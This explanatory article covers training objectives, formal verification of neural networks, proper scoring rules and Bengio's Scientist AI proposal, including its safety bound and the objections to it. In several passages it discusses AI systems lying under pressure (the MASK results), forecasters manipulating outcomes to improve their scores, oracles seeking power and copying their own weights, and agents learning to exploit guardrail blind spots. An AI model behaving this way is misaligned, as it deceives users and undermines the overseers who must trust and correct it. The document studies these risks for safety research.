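# Training objectives and formal guarantees about neural networks

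## What an objective is, what a guarantee is, and what lies between them

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its output depends on the input and on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. A training algorithm starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them to reduce a single number, called the objective or loss, which it computes from the network's outputs on training examples.

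A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has some stated property. For many optimisation problems, engineers can prove that a solution is the best one, or that it falls short of the best by no more than a known amount. The evidence about neural networks is usually weaker, because developers test the network on examples and infer how it will behave on other inputs. But the training objective is an exact formula, so researchers have asked whether a well-chosen formula could let them prove something about how the trained network behaves, for instance that it answers questions honestly.

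### The objective and its surface

Take a forecaster so crude that it has a single weight, θ, and always predicts that tomorrow's noon temperature will be θ degrees. Its training data are two thermometer readings, 2 degrees and 4 degrees. Square the error on each reading and take the average:

J(θ) = ½[(θ − 2)² + (θ − 4)²] = (θ − 3)² + 1

The graph of J is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at θ = 3, where J equals 1. J cannot reach 0 because no single number matches both readings.

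The objective of a large network has the same form. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, write it as

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Ω(θ)

where θ now stands for all the weights together, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on the i-th of n training inputs, yᵢ is the answer recorded in the data, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the two. The last term, Ω, is an optional extra charge that favours simpler settings of the weights. For the forecaster, ℓ is the squared error and Ω is zero.

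With two weights instead of one, the graph of J would be a surface with hills and valleys. Researchers still use the term "loss surface" for networks with billions of weights, where the graph can't be drawn. A local minimum is a setting of the weights where no nearby setting has a lower loss. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss, written J*, that this network can reach on this data. The optimality gap, J(θ) − J*, is how much lower the loss could still go.

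The standard way to minimize an objective is gradient descent. As the lecture slides for Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* describe it, the algorithm computes the gradient (the slope with respect to each weight), moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats until the gradient is small. For the forecaster, the slope is 2(θ − 3). If the weight starts at θ = 4, where the slope is 2, a step size of 0.1 moves it to 3.8. The slope there is 1.6, so the next step moves it to 3.64. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps the weight is about 3.11.

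The procedure uses only the slope at the current point, so on a surface with several valleys it can settle in a shallow one even when there is a much deeper one elsewhere. This cannot happen if the function is convex. *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) defines a function as convex if it always lies on or below its chords, the straight lines that join two points of its graph. Bubeck proves in two lines that every local minimum of such a function is a global one. Let x be a local minimum and y any other point. A very short way from x towards y, the surface is no lower than at x, because x is a local minimum, and no higher than the chord from x to y, because the function is convex. The chord therefore does not slope downwards from x, so y cannot be lower than x. The loss surfaces of ordinary neural networks are not convex, so the argument does not apply to them.

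### A guarantee small enough to check by hand

Suppose training stops at θ = 3.1 and the engineer doesn't know where the bottom of the bowl is. She can measure the slope there, which is 0.2. Even on a convex surface, a small slope alone doesn't prove that the loss is close to its minimum. If the slope stayed at 0.2 for a hundred units, the loss would fall by 20.

What she needs is a lower limit on how sharply the surface curves. A function is strongly convex with constant μ if, for every pair of points θ and y,

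J(y) ≥ J(θ) + J′(θ)(y − θ) + (μ/2)(y − θ)²

The right-hand side is a parabola that touches the graph of J at θ and stays under it everywhere else. Its lowest value is J(θ) − J′(θ)²/(2μ). Since J never drops below the parabola, J* cannot be lower than that value either, and so

J(θ) − J* ≤ |J′(θ)|² / (2μ)

*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) contains the same derivation for any number of weights, with the length of the gradient in place of the slope. The forecaster's J has a curvature of 2 at every point, so μ = 2 and the gap is at most 0.2²/4 = 0.01. The loss at θ = 3.1 is 1.01, so the engineer knows, without finding the minimum, that no value of θ can bring the loss below 1.00. The bound is exact here because J is a parabola. If she could show only that μ is at least 1, the bound would be 0.02, which is looser but still correct.

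The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls a small gradient under these conditions "a certificate of near-optimality". The certificate does not depend on how anyone arrived at 3.1, so gradient descent and a random guess get the same 0.01. Computing it requires a value for μ, and Boyd and Vandenberghe recommend using the bound to decide when to stop only "if you know m, which usually you do not" (their m is μ).

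It certifies only the value of J. The engineer has learned how well a constant can fit two thermometer readings, but nothing about tomorrow's weather.

### Three steps from a low loss to a behaviour

A proof has to cover three steps to get from the objective to a claim about what a network will do, and each step can fail while the other two hold.

The weights that training finds must be near the minimum. The strong-convexity bound proved this for the forecaster. For a network, Yeganegi and colleagues point out, a flat training curve could mean that training has reached a global optimum, a poor local one, or merely the limit of that particular optimiser. It is easier to prove that training fell short of the minimum than that it came close. If someone can construct another setting of the same network with a lower loss B, the gap between the trained network's loss J(θ) and the minimum is at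 least J(θ) − B. If nobody finds such a setting, one may still exist, so an upper bound on the gap requires a further argument about every setting the search left out.

Low loss must also carry over to inputs outside the training data. If the temperature on the third day is 9 degrees, the forecaster that predicts 3 has a squared error of 36 for that day, but J is unchanged because it doesn't include the third day. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a network receives in use differ from those it trained on. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an AI weather reporter. It trains on reports with temperatures that average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5, and then receives reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C and the standard deviation is 4. After such a shift, a system may perform badly. It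 may also remain capable but pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it for, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

Finally, the behaviour with the best score must be the behaviour that people wanted. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the true temperatures were 4 and 6 and the best constant forecast is 5, but J, though convex, still has its minimum at 3. A similar problem arises when developers cannot directly measure what they want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and two related methods all optimise imperfect proxies.

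### Checking the finished network instead

One can also leave the objective alone and verify the trained network, which means proving that it has a property for every input in a stated set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that testing differs because each test checks only one input, and a region of possible inputs contains far more than anyone can try.

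Verification needs a specification, an exact mathematical statement of the property to be checked. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ), with Φ on inputs and Ψ on outputs. The verifier, the checking program, must decide whether the network's output N(x) satisfies Ψ for every input x that satisfies Φ. It returns either a proof or a counterexample. The most common specification is local robustness. For a photograph that the network correctly classifies as a stop sign, Φ admits every image whose pixels differ from the photograph's by less than some small amount, and Ψ requires the label to remain "stop sign".

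A sound verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always settles whether the property holds. Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete. For example, suppose the specification requires a positive output, and the network's actual outputs over the whole input region run from 0.2 to 0.9. Finding this range exactly takes a lot of computation, so the verifier computes a wider range that is certain to contain it. If the wider range runs from 0.1 to 1.2, the property is proved. If it runs from −0.1 to 1.2, the verifier cannot tell whether the property holds, even though it does. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes such false alarms and the usual remedy, branch and bound, which splits the input region into pieces, computes a tighter range for each, and keeps splitting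 until the property is proved for every piece or one piece yields a real counterexample.

A verification method can be sound on paper while the software that implements it has bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems that the annual contest included to catch such bugs. Every specification in the set is false, with a planted counterexample that standard search methods have trouble finding. A verifier that reports a proof on any of these problems very probably has a bug.

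A specification of this kind relates a network's inputs to its outputs. "The forecast is correct" is not such a specification, because tomorrow's actual temperature is neither an input nor an output. "The forecast is the outcome to which the system's own model assigns the highest probability" is not one either, unless someone can identify precisely where in the network that model is.

### Truthful and honest

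Those two rejected specifications require different things. A truthful answer is true, while an honest answer is the one that the speaker's model of the world makes most probable, even if that model is mistaken. Suppose a host's kitchen clock stopped at ten past four without anyone noticing, and it is now five. If a guest asks the time and the host looks at the clock and says "ten past four", the answer is honest but false. If the host believed it was ten past four but said "five o'clock" to get the guest to leave, the answer would be true but dishonest.

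Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty formally. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, given what the agent has observed, the agent's own model gives no other value a higher probability. An honest answer therefore need not be a confident one. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 40%, cloud 35% and rain 25% is honest when it answers "sunshine", even though it considers that answer more likely wrong than right. Truthfulness may be too much to demand of a system that does not know everything, but such a system can always be honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent in a position to guess the right answer.

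Other researchers apply the word "honest" to a system's probabilities instead of its single answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) count a system as honest if it aims at the posterior and no preference about the effects of its answers shifts its probabilities. The posterior is the set of probabilities you get by updating a starting set on the data. They note that this definition also "allows for fallibility", because the data may be too few or the starting probabilities bad.

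This difference can be measured in language models. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave each model a reason to state something false, such as a request for misleading publicity. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and counted a lie whenever the earlier statement contradicted that belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). This result depends on treating a consistent answer given without pressure as a belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no workable definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

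### Five views on where a guarantee can come from

Some researchers rely on the objective. Bengio and colleagues propose one that measures how far a system's predictions are from the posterior, so that only honest predictions reach the minimum. Others want the property to hold for every setting of the weights. In *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026), a network layer stays monotone (its output moves in a known direction as an input rises) throughout training, whatever the loss or the data. The verification community would allow any training and then prove that the finished network meets its specification. A fourth group would attach proofs to individual outputs or to the system around the network. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) defends certificates for single cases, arguing that no fixed verifier can certify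 them all. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that, under standard assumptions, no formal certificate can show that an AI system is aligned (does what people intend) over open-ended inputs.

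## The view that the right objective makes honesty its only minimum

The case for relying on the objective starts from an old result about forecasting. Some scoring rules for probability forecasts give the best expected score only to a forecaster who reports the probability she believes. If developers could train an AI system on such a score, every flattering or deceptive answer would have a higher loss than the honest one, and nobody would need to list the forms deception can take.

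### How a score can reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The logarithmic score charges her −ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to whatever then happened. If she reports a probability of rain q, she pays −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it stays dry, so she expects to pay

C(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Reporting 0.7 costs her 0.611 in expectation. Reporting 0.9 costs 0.765, and retreating to 0.5 costs 0.693. To see that nothing beats 0.7, replace it with a general probability p and take the slope:

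C′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss has its only minimum where the report q equals p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if, as here, the honest report has a strictly better expected score than any other.

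Some plausible scoring rules don't make honesty the only minimum. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is instead 1 − r, where r is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected penalty of 0.42, but claiming to be certain of rain lowers it to 0.30, so she does better by exaggerating.

Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster still has an expected loss of 0.611 because rain is uncertain. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.154 to the expected loss, and this excess is zero only when the report equals the belief.

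Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that characterizes every strictly proper scoring rule. The theorem uses a curve G, which gives the expected score of an honest report (the expected cost with its sign reversed) for each possible belief. A rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex and the expected score of any other report is the height, at the true belief, of the straight line that touches G at that report. For the logarithmic score and a true belief of 0.7, G is −0.611, while the line that touches G at 0.9 has a height of −0.765. A strictly convex curve lies above each such line except at the point of contact, so only the honest report minimizes the expected cost.

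Developers already use such a rule. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. But this loss scores forecasts of the next word, so it rewards honesty about text. If 60% of the web pages that begin a certain sentence complete it with a popular myth, a model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 60%. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each copy would push a model trained this way further towards repeating it. To get honest answers about the world, developers have to make the probabilities about the world instead of the next word.

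### Separating a claim from its truth

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a design that does this, called Scientist AI. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director. Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network Q that takes a statement y and context x and returns Q(y | x), a probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

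Before training begins, software rewrites every source into one of two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record that somebody said something, with the author, place and date. For instance, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, which is a true record of a false claim.

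The Predictor is trained to match the posterior P_n, which results from updating a prior (the starting probabilities) on the n records in the dataset. The prior covers a broad range of causal models of the world and might, for example, favour models with short descriptions.

An example shows how this differs from predicting text. A newspaper prints that a bridge is closed. Before reading it, you gave closure a probability of 10%. You think the paper would print this with probability 0.8 if the bridge were closed and 0.05 if it were open. The probability of seeing the report was therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.125. The case where the bridge is closed contributes 0.08 of that, so the posterior probability of closure is 0.08/0.125 = 64%. If a hundred websites then copy the newspaper without checking, the copies add no evidence about the bridge, and the probability stays at 64%. But a next-word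 predictor trained on those hundred pages would assign a higher probability to "closed" as the next word.

Nobody recorded whether the bridge was closed, so its closure is a latent variable that the system has to infer. The Explainer, one component of the system, proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Whenever the record is that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. Training on the newspaper's report therefore also adjusts the probability that the bridge was closed. The same applies in fields such as history or politics, where almost all the data are things people said. The Explainer also helps with hard questions from users. Given a mathematical conjecture, for example, it can propose several proof sketches, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over them.

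The last component is a guardrail, which uses the same Predictor to decide whether to release an answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this, so the system returns the symbol "noprediction".

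### Two requirements on training

Bengio and colleagues state what the training must satisfy as a series of numbered requirements. Requirement 3.34 makes honesty the only minimum. The objective J must never be negative, and the posterior must be its unique global minimiser:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P_n

The rain forecast suggests one possible objective, which is to average the extra expected loss of the Predictor's answer over the honest one (the 0.154 above) across all questions, giving every question some weight. The average is zero only if every answer is honest. But computing it requires the posterior's answers, and Bengio and colleagues describe the exact posterior as intractable in general. The requirement on J doesn't specify a formula, so engineers still have to find an objective that has this minimum and that they can compute. Getting training to reach the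 minimum is a separate problem.

Requirement 3.36 forbids rewarding or penalising a Predictor for what its answers would bring about once people use them. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the weights, and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the network. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as subtler practices such as keeping whichever version turned out most accurate after release.

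Bengio explained the reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Earlier researchers assumed that developers would train oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, by reinforcement learning to make good predictions. Such a system could raise its future score by misleading people now, for instance into giving it more computing power or making the world easier to predict. Under Requirement 3.36, the score depends only on a fixed dataset about the past, so manipulating the future does not raise it.

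The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on this ability. If developers later observe what the answers led to, they may add those observations to the dataset for a new training run.

### A bound on how often training produces a dangerous Predictor

At the exact minimum of the training objective, the Predictor equals the posterior, so the system is as safe as a guardrail run by the posterior would be. But no real training run ends exactly at the minimum, and Bengio and colleagues also want the safety argument to cover the imperfect networks produced during training.

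They let the designers name a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as the system copying its own weights to an outside server. To measure how dangerous a Predictor is, they compare the log-odds of H when the system answers questions behind its guardrail with the log-odds when it never answers. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so going from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.7.) The Predictor counts as dangerous if answering raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, a limit the designers set.

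Now sort all possible Predictors by their loss into narrow bands. Those within a band are all about equally far from the posterior, but some may be dangerous and others harmless. Two numbers describe the danger:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, under the distribution from which training draws its random starting weights.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can concentrate on the dangerous ones: in no band does it multiply their share by more than C_bad.

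Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step t of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Suppose that before training, at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in each band, and that C_bad is 100. Then after training, at most one in 10,000 is dangerous in each band. The trained Predictor lies in some band, so its chance of being dangerous is at most one in 10,000.

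The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite and that training never produces a kind of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. But a finite C_bad can still be large. If it were a million, the bound in this example would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. How useful the bound is depends on the size of the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

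They argue that R_shell is small because causing the harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, every reply from a mental-health chatbot must pass the guardrail, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. For H to occur, the Predictor would have to misjudge as safe perhaps 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

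Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration treats errors as independent. All of a network's answers come from the same weights, so a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a thousand had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.001.

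An appendix to the paper replaces the independence heuristic with geometry. It bounds the dangerous share of a band B at step t by

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

Here d_B is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B measures how steeply each of those dimensions makes a harmful pattern rarer. Three other terms offset this effect: N_H(B), the number of harmful patterns; K_B^μ, any bias towards danger in the random starting weights; and K_B(t), which measures how well the features that steer training, such as gradients, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues prove how rare harmful patterns are in an idealised band where errors are equally likely to point in any direction. If the band has 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm, those 100 contain 1% of the squared error on average. By their formula,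 the chance that they contain 10% or more is below 10^−313. They warn that this advantage can collapse in a real network if the harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which the loss barely changes. A flaw shared by many answers could be such a direction.

In the interview, Bengio gave a simpler intuition. He said the guarantee rules out anything that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck, and asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" This makes the guarantee sound stronger than it is, because the theorem compares the trained Predictor with random networks *in the same loss band*. In the low bands where training ends, those networks happen to predict about as well as the trained one, so the claim that they are harmless depends on the coordination argument alone, not on incompetence.

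The argument that C_bad is small relies on Requirement 3.36. Since nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as accuracy. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations by testing whether gradients or curvature predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. They also suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

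| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The logarithmic score is strictly proper | Proved |
| The bound C_bad × R_shell holds at every training step | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| The posterior is the only minimum of J | Requirement on the design |
| No training signal comes from consequences | Requirement on the design |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| R_shell is small | Argued, with a proof for an idealised band |
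| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions users ask | Assumed |
| The Predictor gives factual statements their intended meaning | Argued, and open to experiment |
| A guardrail run by the posterior keeps total risk below A_safe | Assumed |

The assumption in the last row does not follow from checking answers one at a time. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of H by an acceptable 0.01, and the increases add up to 10, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%. If the posterior failed this test, Predictors very close to it would probably fail too, so R_shell would be near 1 and the bound would be useless.

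The measure of danger also uses the posterior's probabilities, not the true ones. Suppose the dataset contains no sign that a compound is poisonous. Under the posterior, explaining how to make it carries little risk, so a Predictor that matches the posterior counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a question separate from their theorem. They also leave out honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents that people build on top of one. The whole design depends on rewriting the sources, but they give only requirements for doing so, not an algorithm. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

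### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The proof that the logarithmic score rewards honesty took the chance of rain as fixed. Some forecasts change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast p and react to it, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is honest here if it is still right after publication, that is, if f(p) = p. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%.

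With the logarithmic score, a forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected loss of 0.325, and a forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.673. Announcing 97% raises the probability of a run to about 94% and gives a lower expected loss of 0.252. A forecaster that minimises its expected loss will therefore exaggerate the probability of a run and make one nearly certain, when it could have announced 10% and left the bank fairly safe.

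The expected score of an honest report, G, is higher the closer the true probability is to 0 or 1, because near-certain events are easy to forecast. When the forecast can move the outcome, the forecaster gains by pushing the outcome towards certainty. At an honest forecast, the slope of the expected score is G′(p) × f′(p), which is zero only if G is flat there or the forecast has no marginal influence on the outcome. For the logarithmic score, G is flat only at 50%.

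Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one honest forecast exists and another forecast scores better. Under mild conditions on how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best forecast (unless it claims certainty about some outcome) is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that keep the error as small as they like if the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that, except when the true probability is 50%, honesty is not even a local optimum, however large the penalty for a discovered misreport.

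Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of either 90% or 20% would be wrong, because patients get the extra care if the forecast is 90% and don't if it is 20%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the patients don't get extra care, and 90% of them die.

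Bengio and colleagues reply by separating the forecast from the decision to release it. The surrounding software queries how likely a bank run would be *if the system announced 10%*, then 60%, 90% and so on. Each query has a single answer under the posterior. The software then selects a forecast that would still be right once released. If there are several, it follows explicit rules that people have audited, and it can select the one with the least predicted harm, which for the bank is 10%. If there are none, as in the hospital, it can select the forecast that comes closest, though it may make more sense there to show the doctors both conditional answers.

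For this to work, the Predictor must answer the conditional questions without trying to affect which forecast the software selects. The simple version of Requirement 3.36 forbids explicit rewards for such influence. Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter symmetry requirement, under which training must treat two futures alike if they are interchangeable given the past and the prior. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Its probability of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a Predictor could steer the marker to position 5 and keep it there by forecasting that a move right is more likely whenever the marker is below 5 and a move left is more likely whenever it is above. The symmetry requirement rules this out, because any pull towards 5 requires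 an equal pull towards −5. It does not rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues concede that the stricter requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the simpler one to future work.

Other results support the claim that how a system learns matters here, as well as how it is scored. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures that treat past outcomes as fixed, such as repeatedly retraining on the data produced by the last forecast, lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. But Hudson lists four ways a system could come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to. It might learn to search for high-scoring answers, or carry over a habit from historical data to a setting where its answers have effects. Selection pressures outside training, such as market competition, could favour systems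 that exploit their influence, or developers might build such a system by a method other than gradient-based training. Requirement 3.36 covers selection by the developer during training, but not selection by the market afterwards. For learned search and carried-over habits, the safety case falls back on C_bad and R_shell. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that ensuring the conditional answers are accurate is an open problem.

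Hudson instead proposes using two or more predictors and scoring each by how much it beats the others. If one predictor makes the outcome easier to forecast, all of them benefit equally, so the gain cancels out. Hudson proves that a decision maker can then obtain honest forecasts about the chosen action and pick the action she prefers. In a toy environment, this training also removed manipulative behaviour the models had already learned.

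### Objections to the design

A common worry about capable AI systems is that almost any persistent goal, including accuracy, gives them a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Bengio and colleagues answer that nothing in the Predictor's training rewards influence over the world, and that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a plan. A network could still develop an internal process that pursues some aim of its own. They reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's proposals or have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem already accounts for. This reply depends on how accurate the estimate of R_shell is.

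A related objection is that the network may represent information that its answers do not reveal. Extracting this information is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and Friedl and colleagues have proved an impossibility theorem about it. Bengio and colleagues accept that they solve the problem only in part, since a network could have beliefs that no natural-language statement expresses. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety, because such a system may fail to reveal knowledge but will not lie when it expresses high confidence.

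In fields with few recorded facts, "x is true" may not come to mean what it should. Many records of people saying x fit both the hypothesis that x is true and the hypothesis that most people believe x. Bengio and colleagues expect the first hypothesis to be favored in general, because one fact can explain measurements, translations, arguments and testimony together, whereas beliefs need a separate explanation in each context. This seems plausible for the shape of the Earth, but less so where an error is widespread and no measurement contradicts it, and Bengio and colleagues treat the point as something to test. They promise less for moral claims, because the dataset records who said that torture is wrong, and nothing guarantees that the Predictor will converge on moral truth.

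*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticises an earlier version of the proposal. It argues, among other things, that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what, because a correlation between two things fits several causal explanations. One commenter replied that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say what causes what. Another answered that a system relying on this would only index human knowledge. Bengio gives a better reply in his interview, where he says that the dataset can include experiments and the recorded actions of any person or AI system, so the Predictor can learn from interventions that others made. The Predictor would still be at a disadvantage when the decisive experiment hasn't been done. Bengio would have a separate agent, behind the guardrail, choose such experiments by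 how much information they should yield.

The post also warns that a harmless question can have a dangerous answer. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that involves building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to withhold such answers, but this works only if the Predictor detects the danger. Bengio agrees that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal. LawZero intends to build agents this way, but the July 2026 theorem doesn't cover them.

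In the nearer term, LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that screens the actions of other companies' AI agents. Bengio said in the interview that no guardrail will ever be perfect, and that an agent trained separately could learn to find the cases the guardrail gets wrong. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and keeping the agent away from questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. That is not possible when the agent belongs to another company. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider arrangement that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

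Cost may decide whether anyone tries the full design. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, since only the objective and the data processing change. But his mathematical guarantees require a network trained from scratch on rewritten data. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper for companies. Bengio thinks this is worth doing and might make models measurably more honest, but the guarantees would no longer apply.

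## The view that the property should hold for every setting of the weights

The bound that Bengio and colleagues prove contains two numbers that nobody can compute, and one of them describes how training selects among possible networks. Some properties can be guaranteed without a number like that, because engineers can build a network that has the property for every setting of its weights, including whichever setting training produces.

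### Outputs that can only rise

Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed and the wetness of the road. The prediction should never fall when either input rises. An ordinary network trained on noisy measurements may break this rule, for instance by predicting 30 metres at 50 km/h and 27 metres at 60 km/h.

A typical network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function called an activation. One common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose that no weight is negative and that the activation never decreases. When the speed rises, every sum in the first layer rises or stays the same, and so do the layer's outputs. The same holds for each later layer, including the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural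 Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) contains this proof, which does not use the data or the loss.

Gradient descent could still push a weight below zero. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* avoids this by training unconstrained parameters and using their squares as the network's weights. If a training step moves a parameter from 0.3 to −0.2, the weight goes from 0.09 to 0.04.

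Archer and Wang used non-negative weights for this purpose in 1993. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains the main drawback, which is that a convex activation such as ReLU makes the whole network convex. Suppose a drug has an effect of 0 at no dose, 8 at one tablet and 10 at two. A straight line between the effects at zero and two tablets passes through 5 at one tablet, so a convex network that is right at both ends can predict at most 5 there. Even if the network spreads the error over all three doses, its prediction for at least one of them must be off by 1.5 or more.

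Other designs remove this drawback, so the restriction doesn't have to exclude any function that has the property. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the layers alternate between an activation such as ReLU and its mirror image, which keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gets the same generality by combining maxima and minima, which also never fall when their inputs rise. However, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cites results showing that monotone networks with too few layers lose expressive power.

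### Outputs that can only change slowly

Engineers can also limit how fast the output changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a constant for the whole network. If three layers amplify a change by at most 2, 3 and 0.5, the network amplifies it by at most 3.

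This gives a cheap proof of local robustness. An image classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the highest. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the gap between the top two can shrink by at most √2 × d, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The label therefore cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

r = (top score − second score) / (√2 × L)

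The network has already computed both scores, so the certificate costs almost nothing extra.

A large gap proves nothing if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula needs a gap of only 0.34.

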